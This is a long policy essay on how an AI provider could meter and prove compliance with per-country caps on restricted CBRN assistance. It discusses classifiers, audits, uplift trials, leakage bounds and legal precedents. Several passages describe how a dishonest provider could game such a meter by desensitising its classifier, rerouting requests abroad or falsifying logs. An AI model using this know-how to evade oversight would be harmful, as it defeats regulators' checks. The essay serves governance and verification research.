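# Metering AI use by jurisdiction and capability to enforce regional restrictions

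## What a provider would have to prove

Governments already restrict some technologies by destination. Export-control law, for example, may let a company sell a chip in one country but forbid the sale, or require a licence for it, in another. A regional limit on AI use would apply this idea to a service. The provider, the company that runs an AI model and answers users' requests, could still serve every country, but a law or treaty would limit how much help of one dangerous kind it gave users in a given place. The obvious candidate is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Answers in the limited category are called restricted assistance. The regional cap is the most restricted assistance that may go to one jurisdiction in one period, and the meter is the whole system that attributes, classifies, counts and reports use.

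No complete meter of this kind is in operation, and most AI rules do not address metering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds in the EU AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice. All of them concern the computation used to train a model, and none creates a duty about its later use. The proposal closest to a regional cap comes from export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes audits that would add up the computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer, using allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics. An auditor could then check the total against a limit on sales to non-US customers, if the US government ever set one. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access.

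Computing power is a poor proxy for dangerous help. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need exceptionally large amounts of it. A dangerous answer can take less computing power than a long harmless one, so a regional cap has to count answers by their content.

### How an AI service answers a request

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training has fixed. Running the model on a new request is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Most customers of the large providers never hold the weights. They send requests over the internet, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's own software send a request and receive the answer. Every such request passes through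 the provider's servers, which makes counting possible in the first place. (An open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run, offers no such point of control.)

For each API request, the provider's system creates a usage record of how many tokens were in the request, the answer and, for some models, the model's reasoning. Providers bill from these records and store them as usage logs. Token counts cannot distinguish a request about baking from one about pathogens, so the provider also needs a capability classifier, an automated system that labels a request or answer as inside or outside the restricted category.

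A classifier can miss a request for restricted assistance or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. Suppose users in one country send a million requests in a month, and 100 of them call for restricted assistance. A classifier with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 90 of the 100, along with about 1,000 harmless requests. If the provider blocks everything flagged, users still receive ten restricted answers, but the provider counts none of them because its count relies on the same classifier.

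### The parties and their secrets

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the party that must demonstrate compliance the Prover and the party that examines the evidence the Verifier. Here the Prover is the provider, and the Verifier might be a regulator, a treaty body, a foreign state or an auditor. Everyone involved has secrets to protect, so the provider can't simply hand over its logs.

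The provider wants to protect its weights, its sales figures by country and the details of how its classifier works, which would help people evade the classifier. Users want to protect their conversations, which may contain unpublished research or medical facts. Often a cloud reseller is also involved, a company that offers another firm's model on its own platform, as Google does with Anthropic's models on Vertex AI. The reseller wants to protect its customer list, and it may hold records that the provider lacks. Ansari notes that Vertex AI keeps prompts and responses for designated models for 60 days, whatever the model provider's own retention practice. The logs needed to establish one provider's total may therefore be split between two companies.

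The verifier and the governments involved also have secrets to protect. The verifier may want to probe the classifier with test questions, and a provider that knew the questions could tune the classifier to pass. The government that imposes the limit may be unwilling to publish an exact definition of the category, because a precise list of dangerous questions would help an attacker. The government of the capped country will not want a foreign company, still less a rival state, to learn what its laboratories and ministries have been asking. Harack and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which states believe that the openness needed to show compliance also makes them less safe. More than two countries can be involved. In Ansari's account, a query may come from one country and go to a provider with headquarters in a second, which runs it in a data centre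 in a third, on chips from a manufacturer in a fourth.

### The claim and its five parts

In words, the provider must show that in period $T$ the restricted assistance of category $C$ that it delivered to jurisdiction $J$ did not exceed the cap $L$. To put this in symbols, let $R_T$ be the set of all answers the provider delivered in the period. For each answer $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer counts against $J$ and 0 otherwise, let $c_i$ be 1 if it belongs to $C$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be the number of units it uses up (simply 1 if the cap counts answers). The claim is

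$$N = \sum_{i \in R_T} a_i\,c_i\,w_i \;\le\; L.$$

Nobody can read $N$ off a log, because the classifier only estimates $c_i$ and the provider often has to infer $a_i$. What the provider can offer is an upper bound $U$, a figure that the true total exceeds only with a stated small probability, together with a demonstration that $U \le L$. That demonstration rests on five sub-claims, all of which must hold:

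1. The rule is definite. Everyone knows before the period starts what $C$, $J$, $T$, $L$ and the unit of count mean.
2. The provider has placed each request in the right country, so the values of $a_i$ are sound.
3. The provider recognises restricted answers, or at least knows its classifier's error rates well enough to allow for them.
4. No record is missing from $R_T$. This property is called completeness.
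5. The reported total is honest, meaning that it follows from those records by the agreed calculation.

Strength in one part of a metering system does not make up for weakness in another. A provider with a flawless classifier cannot prove compliance if it leaves out one data centre's logs. Complete logs are also not enough if the provider assigns a subsidiary's requests to the parent company's country when the rule is based on the user's location.

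Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that nobody can check a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. Their example is an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails and which states that "a person approves every external email". They narrow this to emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a written policy. The evidence consists of the agent's log, a separate server's record of approvals and the mail gateway's record of deliveries. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation click and the gateway recorded a delivery, but the approval server, whose log is complete for the relevant time, holds no approval. The claim therefore fails because of records that the agent did not write.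 Like the agent's log, a provider's usage log is not enough to prove a claim by itself, so the fourth and fifth sub-claims need evidence from outside the provider's control.

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. The same verdicts apply to a regional cap, but the evidence needed for a contradiction changes if the cap is positive. One authenticated violation contradicts a claim about every email or a claim to have obeyed a ban. To contradict a claim to have stayed within a positive cap, the verifier needs authenticated records that add up to more than $L$. Missing records could not reverse that verdict, because no term in the sum is negative. Supporting a claim is much harder, because it requires all of $R_T$.

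Researchers working on how to verify AI treaties divide the problem in a similar way. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking that a party's declared uses comply with the rules from checking that it has no undeclared uses. The second check corresponds to completeness. The first covers most of the rest, but Baker and colleagues leave open whether a technical rule achieves its policy purpose, and they consider only activity that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is narrower still, and leaves out both how to choose which workloads to allow and how to check that declared workloads comply. For a regional cap, those are the first and third sub-claims, so progress on data-centre verification would leave much of the problem unsolved.

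Billing research is relevant to the last two. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes an audit that matches each request a provider visibly accepted to exactly one receipt and then recomputes the bill. This kind of audit could expose dropped or altered usage records, though a correct bill contains no information about what the customer asked.

### Bans, caps and licences

A cap allows restricted assistance up to a limit, and a ban is a cap of zero. Under a licence for named users, only vetted people or institutions in the country may receive the assistance. A government can combine caps and licences, for instance by giving each licensed laboratory a quota.

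One reason to set the cap on help with weapons of mass destruction above zero is that the category will include legitimate work. Vaccine developers, public-health laboratories and nuclear-safety engineers ask questions that overlap with those of a weapons programme, and a total ban would cut them off too.

The other reason is that no provider can demonstrate a total of exactly zero as long as its classifier's miss rate might be above zero. In the example above, a provider that blocked every flagged request still unknowingly delivered ten restricted answers. A better classifier would lower that number, but the provider still couldn't prove it was zero. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the basic challenges of AI verification, and "we never supplied this" is one of the hardest negative claims to prove. A legislature could keep the ban but accept,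 as sufficient evidence of compliance, an upper bound on the total that is below some small tolerance. The provider would then have to prove the same thing as under a positive cap, although each violation discovered would still be unlawful.

A serious argument against tolerance is that harm does not rise in proportion to the count. Fifty trivial answers to fifty students matter less than five that complete one group's project. A cap limits exposure across a population but cannot guarantee that nobody obtains a critical answer.

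Licences ease part of this difficulty by letting legitimate research through without raising the limit for everyone else. The formula's sum then excludes answers to licensed users. But the provider must prove who its users are as well as where they are, and it still needs the classifier for unlicensed users. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as unsolved research questions how to detect requests for dual-use capabilities reliably and how to control access to those capabilities using a person's authorised identity.

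### Which parts exist

Ansari's paper, dated September 2026, is the fullest inventory of the available components. It rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Ansari began with 27 candidates and kept only those that were distinct from the others and supported by both an academic source that worked out the mechanism and vendor documentation showing whether the feature was present. The vendor evidence covers Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI as of 22 May 2026.

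The readiness scale has four steps. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms are rated "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider runs the underlying technology commercially. Two are "near-term" (two to three years of integration work), two are rated "requires R&D" (roughly five to ten years), and one is "speculative" (nobody has a production version). A second rater, an engineer who had not seen Ansari's scores, rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect) is 0.74, or 0.53 without the weighting. With only seven mechanisms compared, this is modest support for the scores, and Ansari treats it as such.

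Seven of the fifteen deployable mechanisms are parts a meter would use. In each case the existing feature does a neighbouring job.

| Mechanism | What large services already do | What a regional cap would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and token accounting | Attach a token count to each request | A count of restricted answers |
| Regional monitoring | Log the region that admitted and routed a request | The country whose cap applies |
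| Account identity and tracing | Link requests to a customer account | Verified identity of whoever uses the account |
| Licensing and access control | Grant access by customer, project or key | Access by capability category |
| Output filtering | Block answers that break company policy | A shared category and measured error rates |
| Jurisdiction-bounded inference | Confine processing to chosen regions | Control over where restricted answers go |
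| Rate limiting | Limit requests or tokens per customer | A limit per country and category |

The more serious gap is that the readiness ratings assume a cooperative deployer, as Ansari warns. The deployer is whoever serves the model, which under a regional cap is the provider. Ansari separately rates each mechanism against dishonest deployers of low, medium and high capability. Usage accounting and regional monitoring are not adequate against any of the three, and the other five mechanisms in the table are adequate only against the least capable. Against a state-level deployer, none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate and seventeen are plainly inadequate. Ansari assigned these grades without a second rater, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because a company can falsify logs it writes and switch off filters it runs.

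So the fifteen deployable mechanisms would serve a domestic regulator that largely trusts its companies and can punish them. They would be much less useful to a rival state, which would need evidence the provider cannot forge, and fewer mechanisms in the inventory supply that. Ansari rates trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a chip that can attest which program they are running, as near-term for AI services. Ansari rates zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about hidden data without revealing the data, as requiring R&D. Harack and colleagues give a similar timescale for rules on data-centre computation generally. They conclude that states could not verify such rules today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

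## Choosing the restricted category, the unit of count and the limit

Before the first request arrives, someone has to decide what kind of answer a regional cap limits, what it counts and where the limit lies. Without those decisions there is no definite rule, so the first sub-claim fails and the others hardly matter. The category is the hardest to choose. AI companies have already written definitions of dangerous capability, but for a different purpose.

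### What the companies' own categories cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background in the field) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human once connected to the right tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of the company's approach.

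Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers all four CBRN fields with one main threshold. A model crosses it by giving actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates known chemical and biological weapons in the hands of individuals or small groups from novel weapons made by better-resourced teams.

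These categories differ between providers. Google includes nuclear and radiological threats, while OpenAI keeps them in a research category for risks it can't yet measure rigorously. The categories also change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its fifth version of the year on 8 July, and the fourth had revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. If a law adopted each provider's definition, every provider would have a different cap and could change it mid-quarter. The rule therefore needs its own definition, with a version number that stays fixed for the period.

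A more basic problem is that the companies' thresholds describe models, while a meter has to classify individual answers. A company decides once, before release, whether a model could help a novice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the High threshold leaves unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. An internal committee can work with that ambiguity, but two auditors who have to sort the same 5,000 answers need a more precise definition.

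### A category that two auditors apply alike

A workable definition could require three things of an answer before it counts: a subject on a closed list, enough detail to act on, and help beyond what the public can already find.

The subjects are the easy part of the restricted category to define, because governments already keep export-control lists of dangerous pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, and an auditor can check whether an answer concerns a listed item. But a category defined by subject alone would also include general reference material, such as encyclopaedia entries about anthrax.

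The level of detail is harder to define. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried a mechanical test as part of a large study at Amazon. A conversation counted as technical instruction if an answer in it contained at least one instruction word, such as "procedure", and one scientific word, such as "gram". Two auditors with the same word lists would always agree. But in every CBRN field at least 96% of the participants who used the model had a qualifying conversation, and the model materially improved their plans in only one of the four fields. So auditors can agree on a test that doesn't pick out the answers that matter. It would be better to specify a reader and ask whether that person could act on the answer. Gupta and colleagues define their non-experts precisely. In biology, for example, a non-expert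 has completed at least one relevant university-level course but not a degree.

For the public-availability test, the rule has to define "public" and set the date at which availability is judged. The sources use very different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google compares it with a world without generative AI, but also considers other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the comparison group used Kimi K3, a rival company's model.

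The choice of baseline changes the count. With a 2021 baseline, an answer counts even if a free open-weight model would give the same one. If the baseline is the best rival model, the category shrinks each time a rival improves, and a provider could report zero while delivering plenty of dangerous help. The rival-model baseline may be right for a company deciding whether its release makes the world more dangerous. For a cap, a baseline with a fixed date and no generative AI is better, because two auditors can repeat the same search and compare their results.

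Evidence from similar tasks is mixed on how closely labellers would agree. *SciHazard* (2026), a set of test questions about scientific hazards, sorts them by intent into four levels: defensive, foundational, dual-use optimisation and explicit weaponisation. On its hazard labels, a committee of language models reached a weighted kappa of 0.96 with human experts, and every disagreement was between adjacent levels. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), which covers cybersecurity, three annotators scored dual-use risk in bands. They gave the same score in only 52.5% of comparisons, though 86.8% were within one band, and the equivalent kappa was 0.65.

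Explicit criteria probably account for part of the gap. But the *SciHazard* labels describe questions, while a cap requires judging how harmful answers are, which *SciHazard* treats as a separate and more subjective task. Disagreeing by one band is also a bigger problem for a cap than for a benchmark. Suppose the cap is 2,000 answers and 4,000 lie near the boundary. A strict auditor who counts 3,000 of them would find a violation, while a lenient one who counts 1,500 would not.

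Gupta and colleagues handled such cases by having two technical and two operational experts score each plan without knowing whether its author had used the AI. An extra expert joined when scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. A regulator could do the same. Before the period starts, it could also make the auditors sort a trial batch, and it could rewrite the definition until they agree well enough.

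### Where biology blurs the line

Some disagreement about what the restricted category covers would remain however carefully it was drafted, because the same knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* notes that the abilities behind scientific progress, such as reasoning over biological data or guiding laboratory experiments, could also help someone recreate a biological threat.

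Legitimate and harmful uses of AI can be very similar, as the laboratory trial discussed below shows. The trial tested whether AI helps novices with the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers asked participants to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus that gene-therapy laboratories use routinely. Nearly every useful answer the AI gave would have been just as useful to an honest student.

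The middle of the *SciHazard* scale is the hardest part to write a rule for, because its "dual-use optimisation" level includes questions about maximising yield, which vaccine manufacturers also ask. If the rule counts this level, legitimate industrial use will take up much of the cap, but leaving it out will miss some of the most practical help a weapons programme could get. One compromise is to count such answers only when they concern a listed agent and leave general technique uncounted. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a similar choice about what to block, with classifiers that target "a narrow class of potentially harmful information". The narrow version is easier to audit but ignores general laboratory skill, which may be what a novice lacks most.

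### What to count

| Unit | What it measures | How someone could game it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests | Demand, as filtered by the classifier | The provider makes the classifier less sensitive | Anyone able to rerun the classifier on complete logs |
| Delivered answers | Restricted help that reached users | Users pack many questions into one request | An auditor with the answers and the category text |
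| Tokens | The length of restricted help | The provider makes answers terser | A billing auditor for length, a subject expert for content |
| Sessions | Episodes of use | The provider changes when a session ends | Mainly the provider, whose software sets the boundaries |
| Distinct users | How many people received help | Several people share an account | Whoever can verify identities |
| Uplift-weighted answers | How much further users got than without AI | The provider picks a trial that shows little benefit | An expert panel for averages, nobody for a single answer |

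Flagged requests are the easiest unit to count, since the classifier already produces the number, but counting them would reward a provider for making its classifier miss restricted requests. In the earlier example of a million requests, a provider that blocked everything flagged would still report about 1,090, although users received only ten restricted answers.

Tokens are an attractive unit because providers already meter them for billing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the laboratory trial just mentioned, provides the best evidence on whether tokens track useful help. Participants' use of the AI over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, yet heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). The interval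 is too wide to rule out a link, but the result does not support using tokens to measure help. Token counts can also understate help, because a short answer can contain the one fact a user needs.

The number of distinct users is a useful unit because it tracks how widely a capability has spread. But it doesn't measure how much each person uses it, so someone who receives 5,000 answers counts the same as someone who receives one. A cap on distinct users might work well as an additional limit.

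That leaves delivered answers as the most reasonable main unit, although "one answer" needs a definition. Software agents complicate the definition because one user instruction can trigger hundreds of calls to the model. The simplest convention is to count everything the model returns to one request as one answer, whether a person or an agent sent the request. An agent then uses up the cap quickly, which seems right if each of its calls returns restricted help.

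### Can anyone measure uplift well enough to count it?

Uplift is the unit closest to what a government cares about. If researchers could measure it precisely, they could use it to set each answer's weight, the $w_i$ in the formula for the total. However, the word's meaning varies by field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers use it for a gain in ability that may create risk, while human performance researchers use it for any measurable gain.

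On computer-based tasks the gains are large. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers report this as a 4.16-fold improvement, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. (That is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.)

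The novices with AI outscored the internet group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology design task, on which they scored 0.53 and the internet group scored 0.58. The researchers suspect this happened because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, although an omitted instruction and some refusals by the models also made the result harder to interpret. If they are right, uplift depends on what materials the comparison group has.

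Results differed in hands-on laboratory work. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers off. Participants worked without human guidance over 39 four-hour sessions. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

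The trial was too small to answer its question. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish. At the rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers from the two studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Planning trials come between the two. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot had eight participants and showed no uplift.

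The Amazon study is the largest, with 527 non-experts across all four CBRN fields. One group wrote attack plans with internet search alone, one had the model from the start, and one planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological field met this standard, and biology showed the least effect. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, a repeat test found no material uplift in the radiological field. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are expert guesses about feasibility.

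Reflection reported the most recent trial in November 2026. The trial covered one pathogen and had few participants. Participants scored lower with Reflection's Beam model than with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Each of these studies measured average uplift for one model, one group of people and one set of tasks, not the uplift from a single answer. Even these averages are imprecise. If a regulator weighted each answer by the proportional gain in success that Hong and colleagues estimated, the weight could be anything from −0.26 to 1.62. At the lower end, every restricted answer would reduce the provider's total. Averaging over thousands of answers would not reduce this uncertainty, because they would all take their weight from the same trial.

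Bigger trials and stronger models would narrow the range, since large effects are easier to detect. Keeping the results current is harder. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and the models they tested are now far behind the best. Uplift trials can help a regulator decide which subjects to put in the category and how urgently to add them, but they can't yet assign a value to a single answer.

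### Why harm does not add up like tonnes

Even if each answer had a precise weight, the weights could not simply be added up like tonnes of steel, because the harm an answer makes possible depends on which other answers the same person already has.

In an invented example, a project has three stages that must all succeed, with chances of 90%, 90% and 2%, so its overall chance is 1.6%. A thousand answers that raise the first stage to 99% would bring the total to only 1.8%, while a single answer that raises the last stage to 20% would bring it to 16%. The laboratory trial was somewhat similar. Most people with AI managed cell culture, but very few finished the sequence. Help with cell culture would have made up most of any count of answers, even though the obstacle was in other steps.

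Two answers may also each be harmless but together complete a step, in which case neither meets the category and the count stays at zero. Repeated copies of an answer add little beyond the first, since someone could post that one online, but if a thousand people receive the same answer, the cap records a thousand units.

### Bounding what a set of answers reveals

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal alternative to judging whether each answer is permissible. It measures how much a set of answers, taken together, teaches someone about a forbidden question.

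Let $q$ be the forbidden question and $a^*$ its correct answer. Before using the model, a person gives $a^*$ the probability $p(a^*\mid q)$. After collecting a set of answers $h$, the person gives it $p(a^*\mid h,q)$. The impermissible information leakage is

$$\mathrm{IIL} = p(a^*\mid h,q)\,\log\frac{p(a^*\mid h,q)}{p(a^*\mid q)}.$$

The logarithm measures how much the belief has grown, and the factor in front gives less weight to growth that still leaves the person unsure of the answer. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leakage is about 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second. This fits the intuition that only the first person has learned the answer.

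For a guarantee, Glukhov and colleagues take the expected leakage over everything the model might return, adding up all the answers to $q$ that count as forbidden. They then require this figure to stay below a limit $\epsilon$ in the worst case, for any set of $k$ requests and any starting beliefs in an agreed range. If a safeguard keeps each single answer below $\epsilon$ without looking at the user's history, they prove that the leakage from $k$ answers is at most

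$$k\epsilon + (\text{a term for dependence between the answers}).$$

The extra term is zero if the answers are independent given what the person already believes. In that case leakage adds up somewhat like tonnes, since the bound grows in proportion to the number of answers.

Limiting leakage also makes the model less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues' example of a safeguard returns the real answer only some of the time and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose a single request could leak at most 2 units, and 100 answers together may leak no more than 1 unit. Each answer may then leak 0.01 units, so the safeguard must withhold 199 of every 200 real answers. The model's usefulness falls in the same proportion wherever the safeguard applies, for vaccine researchers as much as for anyone else.

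There are other reasons a regulator could not simply write $\epsilon$ into a treaty. Someone must still list the forbidden questions and their answers, which raises the category problem again. Someone must also guess the range of beliefs that unknown users start with. The worst case covers every combination of requests, and there are soon too many to manage. The researchers' measurements used multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer is known and beliefs are easy to measure, but real projects have no answer key. Leakage also measures what a person knows, not whether they can do the laboratory work. And because the bound applies to one person's answers, it is better suited to limiting a user than a country.

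I would not expect it to replace a count, then, but it does support adding a limit per user to the limit per country.

### Two precedents for national quantities

Two earlier schemes that set a figure for each country are useful comparisons for a regional cap. The older is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which limits drugs such as morphine to medical and scientific use. Each government sends the International Narcotics Control Board, a treaty body in Vienna, a yearly estimate of how much of each drug it will need. If a government sends no estimate, the Board sets one. Governments can file supplementary estimates when their needs change.

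The estimates limit what a country may make and import, and exporting countries may not knowingly allow shipments beyond them. Each shipment needs permission from both the importing and the exporting government. Both governments report their trade every quarter, so the Board can compare their figures. If exports to a country exceed its total, the Board can notify other governments, which must then stop exporting that drug to the country for the rest of the year, except for supplementary estimates and urgent medical need.

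Much of this drug control system would suit a regional cap on AI use. The limit is set before any trade happens, the supplier must stop when it is reached, and a country with a legitimate need can ask for more. The system also keeps a separate account for each drug, which makes sense because a gram of fentanyl is far more potent than a gram of codeine. An AI rule could likewise set separate caps for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear help.

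The drug scheme's physical checks do not work for AI answers. Inspectors can weigh a drug, and what a country imports must end up consumed, exported or in stock. Nuclear material accounting relies on the same kind of balance. An AI answer has no weight, and its recipient can copy it without limit, so nobody can check deliveries against an inventory. The drug scheme also depends on an importing government that wants the medicine and files its own records. A government under an AI cap may want to evade it, and may have no record of what its residents asked.

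The other precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It left close allies uncapped and kept tight restrictions on countries under arms embargoes, such as China. Most other countries each received an allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A chip's total processing performance is its speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations, which anyone can work out from the specification sheet. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips did not count towards the allocation, and approved data-centre operators had separate allowances.

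In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, so the rule is a precedent for drafting but not for enforcement. Two of its features still matter for AI answers. Exemptions need their own limits, because a buyer can divide a large order into small ones. A national allocation needs one ledger for all suppliers, because if six AI providers each have a cap of 2,000 answers, the country can receive 12,000.

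Limits on AI use can't rely on a convenient unit read from a specification sheet, because no such sheet shows how dangerous an answer is. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, also observes that export controls on intangible goods such as software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical ones.

### An invented rule

The worked examples that follow use one invented rule. A single provider may deliver at most 2,000 restricted answers per calendar quarter to one country, $J$. An answer is everything the model returns to one request. It counts if it meets all three of these tests:

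- It concerns a subject on a closed CBRN list, whose version stays fixed for the quarter.
- It gives instructions that a reader with one completed university course in the field could act on.
- A qualified reviewer could not find equivalent help in a day's search, without generative AI, of material that was public on a fixed date.

Blocked answers do not count, but partly delivered answers count if the delivered part meets the tests. Every answer has the same weight, so $w_i = 1$ and $L = 2{,}000$.

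The limit of 2,000 is not based on any estimate of risk. Participants with AI in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the 37 sessions that a typical participant attended. If every reply had been restricted, the quarter's allowance would have covered fewer than three such participants, or 2,000 people asking one question each.

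## Deciding which jurisdiction a request belongs to

The invented rule caps what a provider delivers to country $J$, so the provider must decide whether each restricted answer counts toward $J$'s cap. That decision sets the value of $a_i$ in the formula for the total. The provider needs a legal test for whether a request belongs to $J$ and evidence that a particular request meets it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two AI models away from all foreign nationals. Lawyers disputed whether the law allowed the order, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign.

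### Five tests and one request

Suppose a Canadian engineer who lives in Singapore works for the local subsidiary of a German company. The engineer sends a request to a US provider, which runs it in a Japanese data centre. The request could plausibly be assigned to Canada based on the user's nationality, Singapore based on residence, Germany based on the employer's parent company, the US based on the provider's home country, or Japan based on where the request is processed.

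| Test | Country the request counts against | What the provider must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | Singapore | The user's location at that moment |
| The user's nationality | Canada | The citizenship of the person asking |
| Who owns the customer | Germany | The headquarters of the ultimate parent company |
| Where the computation runs | Japan | Its own routing records |
| Where the provider is based | United States | Nothing new |

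It is easy to determine where a request is computed or where the provider is based, but either test would be a poor basis for a regional cap. Under the first, a provider could send every request from $J$ to a data centre abroad and report a total of zero for $J$. Under the second, all of a US provider's answers would count against the United States, regardless of who received them.

The other three tests depend on who receives the help. A location test works for limiting what reaches a territory, but it misses the foreign offices of $J$'s companies, which an ownership test would catch. A nationality test applies to people wherever they live, so it would count a chemist who left $J$ as a child and kept its citizenship, but not a foreign scientist working in one of $J$'s weapons laboratories.

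US controls on advanced chips already take ownership into account. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that an exporter needs a licence to send such chips to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or certain other countries, even if the company receiving the chips is located elsewhere. In November 2025, however, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, suspended a broader ownership rule for a year (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). That rule had extended restrictions on certain listed entities to their affiliates.

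The invented rule can count an answer against $J$ if either the user is in $J$ or the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. One answer may then count against two caps, as the engineer's would if Singapore and Germany both had caps. That is acceptable for a limit, but it means the national totals may not add up to the number of answers delivered.

### Is an answer an export?

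The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), contain both a location test and a nationality test. An ordinary export means sending or taking a controlled item out of the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States is a "deemed export" and counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

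These rules assume that something is transferred, but when a user abroad queries a hosted model, only text crosses the border. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things a government might try to control: the weights, access to the running model, and the model's answers.

The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But customers never hold them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the provider's own foreign employees.

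Access is much harder to fit into the regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on since. Under these opinions, using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the word "release". BIS explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of obtaining technology is not a release of it, and someone who queries a model never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

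The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay in the Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

A regional cap would count answers, and the legal case for controlling those looks better. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that some model outputs could meet that definition. Nobody would have to argue about whether an answer was released, since the user plainly receives it. The government would have to say which controlled items the answers help with, but a CBRN rule with a closed list of subjects would already largely identify them. The regulations also exempt published information,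 which the invented rule's public-availability test already excludes. No court has tested this theory, but a cap written into a new statute would not need it.

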